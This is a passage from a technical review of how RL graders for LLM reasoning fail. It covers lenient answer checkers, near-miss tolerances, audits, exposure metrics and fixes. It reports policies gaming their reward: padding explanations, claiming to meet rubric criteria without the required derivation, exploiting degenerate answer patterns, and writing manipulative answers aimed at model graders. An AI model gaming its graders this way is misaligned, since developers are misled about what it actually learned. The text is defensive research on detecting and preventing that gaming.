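Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, a discriminative grader that accepted at most 1.1% of the manipulative answers in any of the six categories. During training, the grader's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 and did not collapse late in training. They argue that a misleading answer can influence the text a generative grader writes before its verdict, and that a discriminative grader writes no such text.

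This was one run with one discriminative grader, and other evidence suggests the opposite. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes training a model to write formal proofs. The rewards came partly from Lean, a program that checks such proofs, and partly from learned graders. The main learned grader's false-positive rate rose to 28.9% by step 250. For two weaker graders that only classify a proof, the rates reached 74.1% and 99.6%.

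Despite its errors, the main learned grader was useful. The policy trained with it finished 1.1 and 2.7 percentage points ahead of two policies graded by Lean alone. Lean ran under a time limit and failed to reward some valid proofs, so recovering those rewards apparently helped the policy more than the false positives hurt it.

More reasoning can also make a grader harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with a grader that reasoned briefly earned high rewards sooner than policies whose grader reasoned longer, but a stronger grader found more reward hacking in the first group's answers. Those tasks had no reference answers, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. Together, these studies suggest that a grader's resistance to exploitation depends on how its developers trained it, what it grades, and whether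 it writes out its reasoning.

### Leaky tests that did little damage

A lenient grader does not always harm the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a collection with about three automatic tests per task. A later extension adds about 105 tests per task, which reject many programs that the original tests accept. Zhang graded five training runs with the original, leaky tests and five with only the added tests, keeping the tasks and settings the same.

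Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before the data existed. After 400 steps of GRPO, the leaky tests had given 8.37 points more training reward than the stricter tests, but the policies performed almost equally on 292 new tasks. The policies trained on the stricter tests were ahead by 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that a difference below 1.5 points would be acceptable.

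The leaky tests did reward bad code. About 15% of the programs they accepted failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures in the main set of runs and found that about 48% of the programs were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how they ran. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so they received all the positive advantage.

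The share of false positives did not grow during training. It was already at its long-run level in the first steps, and the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the affected tasks that Zhang checked. The models also did not settle on a single wrong program. On the task where false positives remained most common, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. A longer, 800-step experiment with two other models also found no growth, though for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

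The study gives strong evidence about one set of tests, but its policies learned little, which limited the damage that lenient grading could do. They had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and even those trained on the stricter tests gained less than three points on new MBPP tasks. A grader's effect may be larger when training teaches the policy more, as it did in the arithmetic study.

### What separates harmful leniency from harmless leniency

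The leaky tests and the arithmetic tolerance both rewarded wrong answers repeatedly, so persistence alone does not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the tolerance rewarded a habit that worked on nearly every question. A policy that calculates only roughly can get within 10% of almost any sum, whereas a program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task is usually useless on the next.

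Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this idea in a very small model that learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 questions, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, kept the number of accepted wrong answers constant, and measured how much of the model's rewarded output was wrong.

In the GRPO runs, training reduced the share of wrong answers by 10 percentage points when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each question, but raised it by 66 points when the checker accepted the same one for every question. This happens because one set of parameters produces the answers to all the questions. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one question, the penalties for it on the other 63 make it less likely everywhere, whereas an answer accepted on every question is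 always rewarded and becomes more likely. The effect disappeared when each question had a separate copy of the model.

Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree, and have not tested it on full-sized language models. In their small model, whether the wrong share rose or fell also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The leaky tests fit the hypothesis only partly, since the share of false positives fell in one of Zhang's three models and held steady in the other two. Near misses are also different numbers on different questions, so the effect of a tolerance can spread from one question to another only through a shared way of producing near misses, which the small model could not represent.

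Evidence from larger models suggests that such habits do spread. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On training questions, the model grader used in training accepted the policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. The difference was only 3 points on new questions, so the policy had mostly memorised individual wrong answers.

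The grader's preferences about the form of an answer carried over to new questions much better. When the grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers in all eight runs. Errors about a whole category of questions also carried over, including when the grader was too strict. One grader rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The policy then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly.

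Yue and Vance conclude that a policy can learn whatever it can detect from the question or its own answer. It can't detect how far its answer is from the reference, but it can detect that it has rounded early or skipped a check. It can do either on any question, so a consistent numerical tolerance should be easy to exploit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric study, the weak grader's wrong credits became a growing share of the policy's apparent progress. That grader also had faults that applied across questions, such as crediting any mention of the right topic.

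The policy must also produce near misses often enough for training to reinforce them. Long decimal sums may offer more chances to be slightly wrong than counting problems do. The size of the effect in the arithmetic study therefore does not reliably predict its size in ordinary competition mathematics, even for a grader with the same tolerance.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that how often a grader makes an error matters less than whether a policy can find and reproduce it.

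### Training with graders that excuse faulty reasoning

No study found so far trains a policy on a grader whose only known flaw is rationalisation, and none of the training experiments that Gupta and Joshi tabulate isolates that flaw. An experiment like the arithmetic one could isolate it. Researchers would take tasks on which a program can check every step, make the checker accept one kind of gap, and measure whether training makes solutions with that gap more common.

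Suppose that, on problems with a checkable answer, a grader rejects every wrong answer but excuses any fault in a solution that reaches the right one. It would give the same rewards as a checker that looks only at the final answer. Training on final answers alone therefore shows what complete answer confirmation bias would do.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a Qwen model and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong. A single reward for the whole solution reinforces those steps along with the sound ones. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that when GRPO rewarded only correct answers, small models' reasoning became less faithful during training.

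*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* found that training with a rubric that grades the reasoning reduced the number of solutions that jumped to a correct answer without valid reasoning from 175 to 50. Cases of a less serious fault, reasoning that does not bear on the outcome, rose from 67 to 118. A grader that excused the unjustified jumps would lose that reduction, but it would leave the policy no worse off than ordinary training on final answers.

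That limit does not apply to proofs, because the argument is the only thing to grade. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a proof-writing model using GRPO, with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was one of the most lenient graders in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, but QED-Nano's grader also works from a rubric, so it may be stricter. But if a grader regularly excused missing steps, a policy could earn the full reward while leaving out the hardest part of a proof.

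Some experiments come close to testing a rationalising grader, but each involves other flaws. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two graders of reasoning quality, a general language model with a rubric and a model trained to distinguish sound reasoning from altered versions. The policy trained with the general model averaged 51.5% on the study's tests, and the policy trained with the other grader averaged 54.9%. The researchers suspect that the general model gave too much credit to fluent reasoning with subtle errors, but its scores may simply have been noisier.

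Process reward models, which score each step of an answer, have a related weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 43% of the reward a policy had gained from such a grader disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers, which means the grader had rewarded wording as well as logic. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that using step-level scores as the reward for a whole answer can amplify the grader's biases. In one such run, according to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

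*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports the closest case. During training with a rubric, the policy's responses increasingly stated that they met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation that the question asked for, and the grader sometimes gave them high scores. The scores fell when a model regraded these responses with instructions to give no credit for such statements alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion. A rationalising grader would produce the excuse itself, but here the grader accepted one that the policy had written.

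## Measuring the biases before training starts

In the training experiments, the damage depended less on how many wrong answers a grader accepted than on which ones. Developers can measure much of this pattern before training by testing the grader on answers they know to be right or wrong. People can label such answers by hand, but constructing them so that the label is certain takes less work.

### Labels by construction

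Suppose the reference answer is 1/2. A grader makes a mistake if it rejects an answer with the same value, such as 2/4 or 1/2 followed by a full stop, or if it accepts one with a different value, such as 3/2. A short program can produce thousands of these altered answers, and nobody has to mark them because each change is already known to keep or alter the value. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing.

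The September 2026 audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* tested its four rule-based checkers this way, applying 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers. Two of the four were the same program, Math-Verify, with one set to read LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use for typesetting, and the other set to read plain expressions.

| Checker | Equivalent forms accepted | Inputs that received a verdict |
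|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade (compares text, then numbers, then algebra) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

These figures cover only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is meant to handle, so a checker isn't penalized for rejecting boxed answers if it wasn't meant to read them. The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX setting's failures, and these are much easier to fix than errors in handling the mathematics itself.

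The last column separates rejections from crashes. The cascade accepted every equivalent form it judged, and its only failures were inputs on which it returned no verdict. This distinction matters even more for wrong answers, because a checker that crashes on all of them appears to have a false-positive rate of zero. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) reports such a case, in which a program that checks structured data accepted none of 80 faulty inputs but had failed to read any of them.

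The September audit also changed whole-number answers by one. Three checkers rejected all the altered answers. The cascade accepted none of them when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of 0.01%. Its overall false-positive rate for these answers was therefore just the share with references of 10,000 or more, which was 16.0% in this test. On AIME problems, whose answers are at most 999, the rate would have been zero.

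Comparing versions of a checker can show which fault causes which errors. Ray wrote a deliberately careless checker for arithmetic answers and corrected it one step at a time. The original took the first number in the text as the answer and accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing the numbers more strictly reduced it to zero.

### Testing a model grader's tolerance

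Testers can read a rule-based checker's tolerance in its code, but they can find a model grader's tolerance only by giving it answers that are off by different amounts. The following design combines published methods and is not an established benchmark.

The tester starts with questions that specify every constant and the required precision, so that a near miss is definitely wrong. For each reference answer, the tester writes a series of wrong numbers at growing distances, with the same number of decimal places as the reference. For a reference of 14.3, the series could be:

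| Distance from 14.3 | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 14.2 | 14.4 |
| 2.1% | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| 4.9% | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| 9.8% | 12.9 | 15.7 |
| 50.3% | 7.1 | 21.5 |

The closest wrong answers in the series are 14.2 and 14.4, because a number such as 14.32 rounds to the reference, 14.3, and may deserve credit. For whole-number answers, the tester includes wrong answers that differ by one from references of different sizes. The test also needs correct answers in several equivalent forms, to catch a grader that rejects everything.

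The grader should run with the same prompt, settings and answer-extraction method as in training. The tester plots the share of answers the grader accepts at each distance from the reference answer. A fixed tolerance produces a sudden drop, while a gradual decline suggests that the grader's tolerance varies from question to question. If the grader accepts as many answers that are off by 50% as by 1%, its problem is not numerical leniency. Answers above and below the reference need separate curves, because a one-sided tolerance did more harm than a symmetric one in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

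Results can be sorted by distance, as Aarnes and Setty (2026) did for fact-checking in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*. They changed numbers in real-world claims and asked models whether the evidence supported the altered claims. Qwen3-8B was wrong 12.0% of the time when the new number was within 10% of the original, and 3.3% of the time when it was more than 100% away.

Numerical leniency would produce such a decline, but the task differs from grading. The model had to find the relevant number in a passage of several hundred words, while a grader often compares two short answers. Many of the claims were also false before the researchers changed them, so the model could have rejected those for other reasons.

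### Breaking one step

Testing whether a grader excuses bad reasoning requires the opposite construction, in which the final answer stays fixed and one step changes. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) did this for simple equations in *Beyond the Answer Key*. A program solved each equation and then produced altered versions of the solution:

| Line | Sound solution | Broken step, right answer |
|---|---|---|
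| Equation | 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5 | 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5 |
| Subtract 2*x* | 2*x* + 7 = −5 | 2*x* + 7 = −5 |
| Subtract 7 | 2*x* = −12 | 2*x* = **−10** |
| Divide by 2 | *x* = −6 | *x* = −6 |

In another version, the error carries through to a wrong final answer. A program using exact arithmetic confirmed every label. The researchers also wrote solutions that take an unusual but valid route, such as doubling both sides first, and put errors in steps of those too. The models had to judge the final answer and the working separately, and name the first faulty step.

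The table shows how often two open models rejected the working.

| Model | Standard route: sound | Standard route: broken step, right answer | Unusual route: sound | Unusual route: broken step, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 73.9% |

When solutions took an unusual route, GPT-OSS 20B rejected 72% of the broken ones and an even larger share of the sound ones, so it was reacting to the unfamiliar route and not to the error. An audit that omits sound solutions can therefore make general strictness look like fairly good error detection.

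The same model caught nearly every broken step on standard routes, although it had missed many of the subtler flaws in the VAIR dataset. The construction also leaves a second fault, because *x* = −6 does not follow from 2*x* = −10, and a grader can reject the solution for either fault. Audits therefore need several kinds of flaw, including omissions. People may have to label some of these flaws, since no program can determine whether a skipped step is acceptable.

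It is also harder to guarantee that an edit to ordinary prose has only the intended effect. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) has a language model rewrite a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps its topic and structure, which should reverse the grader's verdict. It also paraphrases responses and changes their layout, which should not affect the verdict. But a paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning, and a change that is harmless under one criterion can matter under another. For example, extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage.

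For this reason, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, check whether each type of change suits the grader's purpose, whether the rewritten text contains the change, and whether the expected effect applies to that text. They used their tests to rank 11 models on how well they grade a text's faithfulness to its source. This ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.10 for *Judge Reliability Harness*. Ludwick and Hsiao did not test graders of mathematics.

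### Combining the two kinds of error

A useful summary of such tests is selection error, the probability that a grader gives the higher score to the worse of two answers, with ties counting as half. For a grader that only says yes or no, it is the average of the two error rates:

$$\text{selection error} = \frac{\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}{2}$$

GPT-OSS 20B's error rate in choosing between sound and broken solutions is 1.7% when the solutions take a standard approach, but about 52%, slightly worse than chance, when they take an unusual one.

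In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used this measure to predict the effects of training with a faulty grader. A policy with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a program allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten facts about the request determined the decision. The researchers could calculate the correct explanation exactly, so they knew the true reward for every answer.

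One faulty grader checked only whether the facts named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. Its selection error was 20.8%, and its scores were too high on average. During training, the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant facts. The grader's reward rose to 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact grader raised the true reward to 0.87.

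Another grader checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision, much as an answer checker ignores the working. It had a selection error of 50.4%, yet it did less damage. It soon gave every answer full reward, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A higher selection error therefore does not always mean more harm. The researchers also consider whether the grader is too generous or too harsh, and how often all its rewards are the same. When they repeated the experiments with other models and settings, the same kinds of damage recurred, but the amount varied.

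### How many answers a test needs

A false-positive rate from a small test is only an estimate. If a grader accepts 18 of 200 wrong answers, the observed rate is 9%, but the rate on all answers of that kind could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* answers, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

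For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 18 acceptances in 200, the interval is centred on 9.8% and extends 4.0 points each way, from about 5.8% to 13.8%. With 90 acceptances in 1,000, the observed rate is still 9%, but the interval is narrower, from 7.4% to 10.9%.

This method also works when the grader makes no errors in the test, a case where the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width. If a grader accepts none of 200 wrong answers, its true rate of accepting them could still be as high as 1.9%. If it accepts none of 20, the upper limit is 16%. Each point on a near-miss curve therefore needs enough answers of its own, and a test with only 20 at each distance could easily miss serious leniency.

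The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Ten wrong numbers for the same question are not, because a grader that excuses one may well excuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on the same question. If the 200 answers come from 20 questions and the correlation is 0.3, they carry about as much information as 54 independent answers, and the interval widens to between 3.9% and 19.6%. Adding questions therefore narrows the interval more than adding wrong numbers per question.

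To compare two graders, the tester should give both the same answers and count their disagreements. Suppose one grader accepts 18 of 200 wrong answers and the other accepts 10. The first accepts 10 that the second rejects, and the second accepts 2 that the first rejects. If the graders were equally lenient, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. That is evidence of a difference in leniency, even though the Wilson intervals for the two acceptance rates overlap.

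### Why the audit needs the policy's own answers

A constructed test measures what a grader would accept, which can differ greatly from what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated search for text that fools graders, which produced false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset. With more realistic text, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for graders based on Llama models and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

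Constructed answers can also make a grader look better than it is, because a capable policy makes more convincing mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, 15 models solved problems and graded one another's solutions without a reference answer. To control for difficulty, the study compared only problems that every model got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

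The same pattern appeared for nearly all the graders. The researchers' examples suggest that weak models contradict themselves, while strong models reason consistently from an early mistake. Errors in the stored answers may also contribute, because the fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its answers marked wrong that are actually right.

A grader with a reference answer has an easier task, so its detection rate may fall less. Still, a grader that passes a test on a weak model's mistakes may do much worse on a strong policy's. The audit should therefore include answers to the training questions from the policy that the grader will train, and testers should repeat it as the policy improves. These answers don't come with labels. A careful program can label most of the numerical answers, but people have to check at least a sample of the reasoning.

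### Exposure

Sampling the policy also shows how often it writes each kind of wrong answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a study from November 2026, combines this frequency with the grader's false-positive rate. It defines the exposure of a pattern as the number of wrong rewards that the pattern would earn in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

*N* is the number of answers per step, *p* is the share of the policy's answers that show the pattern, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of those that the grader accepts. A pattern with a very high FPR may be harmless if the policy almost never produces it, because few such answers then reach the grader.

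The researchers tested 14 patterns of empty or degenerate answers, which contain no real attempt at the problem. On its own, their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced only 19 answers out of 174,760 that matched any of the patterns. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on examples that included the patterns at different rates, and measured its new behavior from 4,000 answers to each set of questions. They then trained it with GRPO in 36 main runs, using seven graders.

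The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of these runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest FPR in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. In a later run, for instance, the grader accepted one pattern 90% of the time and another 61% of the time. The policy exploited the 61% pattern first. It had written that pattern more than three times as often, so the pattern's exposure was 3.3, compared with 1.4 for the other.

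Exposure also gave some indication of timing, since the policy exploited patterns with higher exposure sooner. In the main runs, it never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. But FPR alone was fairly good at separating the patterns the policy exploited from those it didn't, so exposure was mainly useful for identifying which pattern the policy would exploit first. Exposure did not predict what followed, because the policy sometimes switched later in the run to a pattern that the grader accepted more often.

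The same calculation is possible for near misses. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, 12% of them are near misses, and the grader accepts 30% of those. The exposure is 256 × 0.12 × 0.30, or about 9 wrong rewards per step. This is an extrapolation, because the study tested only degenerate answers. The 1.92 threshold may not apply to near misses.

A near-miss curve makes the calculation more informative. In this invented example, the 12% is divided by distance from the reference:

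| Distance from the reference | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the grader | Wrong rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 3% | 80% | 6.1 |
| 1% to 5% | 4% | 25% | 2.6 |
| 5% to 10% | 5% | 4% | 0.5 |
| All near misses | 12% | 30% | 9.2 |

Two-thirds of the wrong rewards go to the closest near misses, which make up only a quarter of the total.

Whether these rewards reinforce near misses also depends on how the grader treats the policy's other answers, because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. If half the policy's answers are correct, and the grader accepts all of those but no wrong answers except some near misses, it accepts about 54% of all answers. It accepts near misses as a whole less often than that, so training would discourage them on average. But it accepts the closest ones 80% of the time, so training would encourage those. If only a fifth of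 the policy's answers were correct, the grader would accept about 24% of all answers, and training would encourage near misses as a whole too.

In the November study, the policy exploited patterns only on hard questions, where few answers earn a reward and so each rewarded answer has a larger advantage. An audit should therefore report results for hard questions separately. The researchers also tried a score that accounts for the average acceptance rate. It identified the first exploited pattern as often as exposure did, and was better at recognising patterns that the policy would not exploit.

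### Keeping old failures in the audit

When the audit is repeated with fresh answers, the policy may no longer make the mistakes that the audit is supposed to test. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) analyse this problem in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. In one example, an answer to a word problem succeeds only if it is correct and in a box. One grader checks only whether the answer is in a box, and the audit measures how often that grader scores a successful answer above a failed one.

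If a share *q* of the failed answers are in a box, even a perfect box checker cannot tell those from successes, so it wins only half of these comparisons. Its score is

$$(1 - q) \times 1 + q \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

Before training, 16% of the failures had a box, so the perfect checker would score 0.92. After training, 96% had one, so the same checker would score 0.52.

A developer who sees this drop might retrain the grader on the policy's latest answers, which can make the grader worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers used small classifiers to check whether a proposed program for analysing heart signals would fit a device's limits. Retraining these classifiers on recent proposals, with labels only for overall success, reduced their score on older proposals from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91. The score stayed at 1.00 when the labels covered the specific requirement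 and the retraining data included older proposals. The researchers did not test this with language-model graders.

The remedy for near misses and broken steps is to measure each kind of error separately and keep the constructed tests in every audit. If a policy has nearly stopped writing near misses, a sample of its latest answers contains too few to show whether the grader still accepts them.

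## Correcting numerical leniency

If an audit finds that a grader accepts 14.0 when the reference answer is 14.3, the developer can correct the question, the comparison, the tolerance, or the rule for when to consult a model.

### Repairing the question

A grader can't reliably judge an answer of 14.0 if the question leaves open whether 14.0 is correct. The AI company Reflection had this problem while training Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, and model graders were inconsistent about whether to accept a more precise answer, such as 3.51 m/s, or one in different units, such as 351 cm/s.

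Physical constants caused a similar problem. A policy that uses 9.8 m/s² for gravity can get a different answer, and a different reward, from one that uses 9.81. For example, a 6 kg object weighs 58.8 newtons with the first value and 58.9 with the second, to three significant figures. Reflection therefore rewrote questions to specify the precision, the units and any constants.

The same repair works for the 1.43 kg object whose weight is 14.3 newtons if *g* is 10 and 14.0 if *g* is 9.8:

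> Before: What is the weight of a 1.43 kg object?
>
> After: Taking *g* as 10 m/s², what is the weight of a 1.43 kg object in newtons, to one decimal place?

The second version has only one correct answer, so a grader has no legitimate reason to accept 14.0.

Reflection automated the repair of questions taken from online science forums. A model compared each question with its reference answer and rewrote the question until the reference was the only correct answer, without hinting at the value. If that was impossible, it labeled the question unrepairable. A model then attempted the rewritten question several times, and the grader used in training marked the attempts. A final check looked for signs of trouble, such as several attempts that agreed with each other but not with the reference, or equivalent answers that received different marks.

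Reflection also dropped questions that the grader marked inconsistently. This removes noise but would not catch a grader that accepts 14.0 every time. The account does not include a measurement of how much the rewriting improved training.

### Letting a program compare the numbers

Once the question has a single correct answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it, as Zhu and colleagues' program did for emotion ratings. A language model is needed only to find the final answer in the policy's text. The procedure below combines common practices and is not a published standard. For each question, the developer stores the reference value *r*, its unit, the number of decimal places requested, and a tolerance ε.

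1. A model copies the final number and its unit from the policy's text, without seeing the reference answer. The program confirms that the copied words appear in the text.
2. If the program cannot read the copy as a number with a unit, it returns no verdict.
3. The program converts the number to the reference's unit, and rejects the answer if the two units measure different things.
4. It rejects the answer if the converted number, *a*, has fewer decimal places than the question requested.
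5. It accepts the answer if |*a* − *r*| ≤ ε, and otherwise rejects it.

The model's prompt in step 1 must not include the reference answer, because the model might then copy whichever number in the working matches it. For the repaired question, a suitable tolerance is 0.05, half a unit in the last decimal place requested.

| Policy's answer | In newtons | Distance from 14.3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
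| 14.3 N | 14.3 | 0 | accept |
| 14.0 N | 14.0 | 0.3 | reject |
| 14.31 N | 14.31 | 0.01 | accept |
| 0.0143 kN | 14.3 | 0 | accept |
| 14 N | 14 | 0.3 | reject (too few decimal places) |
| 1.43 kg | none | none | reject (wrong kind of unit) |

The program rejects 14.0 because 0.3 is more than 0.05, and it has no way to argue that the difference is due to rounding.

Extraction can still go wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on the MATH problems by up to 10 points. Having the policy state its answer in a fixed format that a program can read directly can reduce this risk. Yang and Wang (2026) did this in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, which tested 14 models on mechanics problems. They checked a random sample of 50 replies, and in each one the program had graded the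 model's own final answer.

Another approach is to give the model grader tools for calculation. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, collected more than 63,000 answers on which model graders had disagreed, and found that inaccurate calculation was the most common source of error. They trained a 4-billion-parameter grader that can run Python code and convert units before giving a verdict. On the harder part of Yan and colleagues' benchmark, this grader was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the model it was trained from and 88.7% for OpenAI's o3.

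Some of that improvement may come from the training rather than the tools. Only 76% of the verdicts that used a tool were correct after the first stage of training, though reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. The model still decides the final verdict, so it could calculate a difference of 0.3 and then excuse it, whereas in the five-step procedure the program's verdict is final.

### Setting the tolerance for each question

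A tolerance of 0.05 suits a simple multiplication, but some problems magnify small rounding errors. Yang and Wang therefore set the tolerance for their harder problems according to how sensitive the answer is to the numbers in the question. They define the sensitivity κ as

$$\kappa = \max_j \left| \frac{\partial \ln y}{\partial \ln x_j} \right|$$

Here *y* is the answer and the *x*ⱼ are the inputs. A sensitivity of 5 means that changing the most influential input by 1% changes the answer by about 5%. The researchers estimated it by changing each input by 0.1% in either direction and solving the problem again. The relative tolerance is then

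$$t = \max(0.01,\ 0.001\,\kappa)$$

The tolerance is thus 1% when the sensitivity is 10 or less. When the sensitivity is higher, the tolerance equals the change in the answer that a 0.1% change in the most influential input would cause. The researchers also set a minimum absolute tolerance for quantities that can be close to zero.

Suppose a rope pulls a crate upwards with a force of 300.3 newtons, and the crate weighs 286.0 newtons. The net force is 14.3 newtons, the same as the weight in the earlier question, but the two answers have very different sensitivities.

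| | Weight: 1.43 × 10 | Net force: 300.3 − 286.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 14.3 N | 14.3 N |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 300.3 / 14.3 = 21 |
| Relative tolerance | 1% | 2.1% |
| Largest difference allowed | 0.143 N | 0.3003 N |
| Verdict on 14.0 N | reject | accept |

The rule accepts 14.0 for the crate because rounding 300.3 to 300, a change of 0.1%, produces it. This is reasonable in Yang and Wang's study, which tested models on long calculations without a calculator, but it is riskier in training. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments showed that a policy can converge on near misses when the checker accepts them. Rounding too early works on many questions, so a policy could make a habit of it. For an exact subtraction like this one, a developer could ask for one decimal place and keep the tolerance at 0.05.

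Yang and Wang also excluded problems with a sensitivity above 50, so the relative tolerance never exceeded 5%. They required every known textbook shortcut to get at least one of a problem's numerical answers wrong by more than 10%, so using such a shortcut would produce at least one answer outside even the widest tolerance.

As a result, their ranking of models stayed the same when they multiplied all the tolerances by up to five. In Pall's study, a model grader applied the tolerance, and changing the tolerance reordered the models. The two studies differ in too many other ways to credit the program alone for the stable ranking.

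Calculating the sensitivity requires a program that can solve the problem, but most training sets store only the answer. A developer can still set the tolerance by type of answer, using half a unit in the last requested digit for a measurement and zero for a count or a year. With zero tolerance for whole numbers, one checker would have rejected the off-by-one errors it accepted for reference answers of 10,000 or more.

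### When to consult a model

Some correct answers will defeat any program, so developers often have a model review everything the rules reject. Suppose the rules accept a share *f*ᵣ of wrong answers and reject a share *n*ᵣ of correct ones. Suppose also that the model accepts a share *f*ₘ of the wrong answers it reviews and rejects a share *n*ₘ of the correct ones. The error rates of the combination are

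$$\text{FPR} = f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_m \qquad\qquad \text{FNR} = n_r \, n_m$$

The false-negative rate can therefore only fall, and the false-positive rate can only rise.

The error rates Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500 show how large the effect could be. If the policy gets 250 of 1,000 answers right, the rules alone would reward 224 answers, all correct. If the model grader's error rates also hold for the answers the rules reject, adding the model would reward about 22 more correct answers and about 252 wrong ones, because it accepts 33.6% of wrong answers.

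A better model does much less harm. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a hybrid of this kind recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. But the 98% figure is an average over all answers. If the rules reject every near miss, the hybrid's false-positive rate on near misses is the same as the model's.

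*SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of university-level science problems, avoids this problem by first using programs to check numbers and units wherever possible. A model grades the answer only when a rule does not apply or cannot parse it. If the program parses both numbers and finds them too far apart, the model cannot overturn the rejection.

| When the model decides | 14.0 against 14.3 | "fourteen point three" against 14.3 |
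|---|---|---|
| Never | reject | reject |
| After every rejection | up to the model | up to the model |
| Only if the program cannot compare | reject | up to the model |

The last arrangement still sends the model the correct answer written in words, but not the near miss. It depends on the program reading numbers correctly. If the program reads the European "3,14" as 314, for example, it will reject a correct answer without sending it to the model.

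A developer can also run a filter that needs little compute before the model grader. For web-search questions, Reflection first looked for an exact match, then rejected any other answer longer than 150 characters or 4.5 times the length of the reference, whichever was greater, and sent the rest to a model grader. The length limit discouraged the policy from hedging by listing several possible answers.

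### The price of strictness

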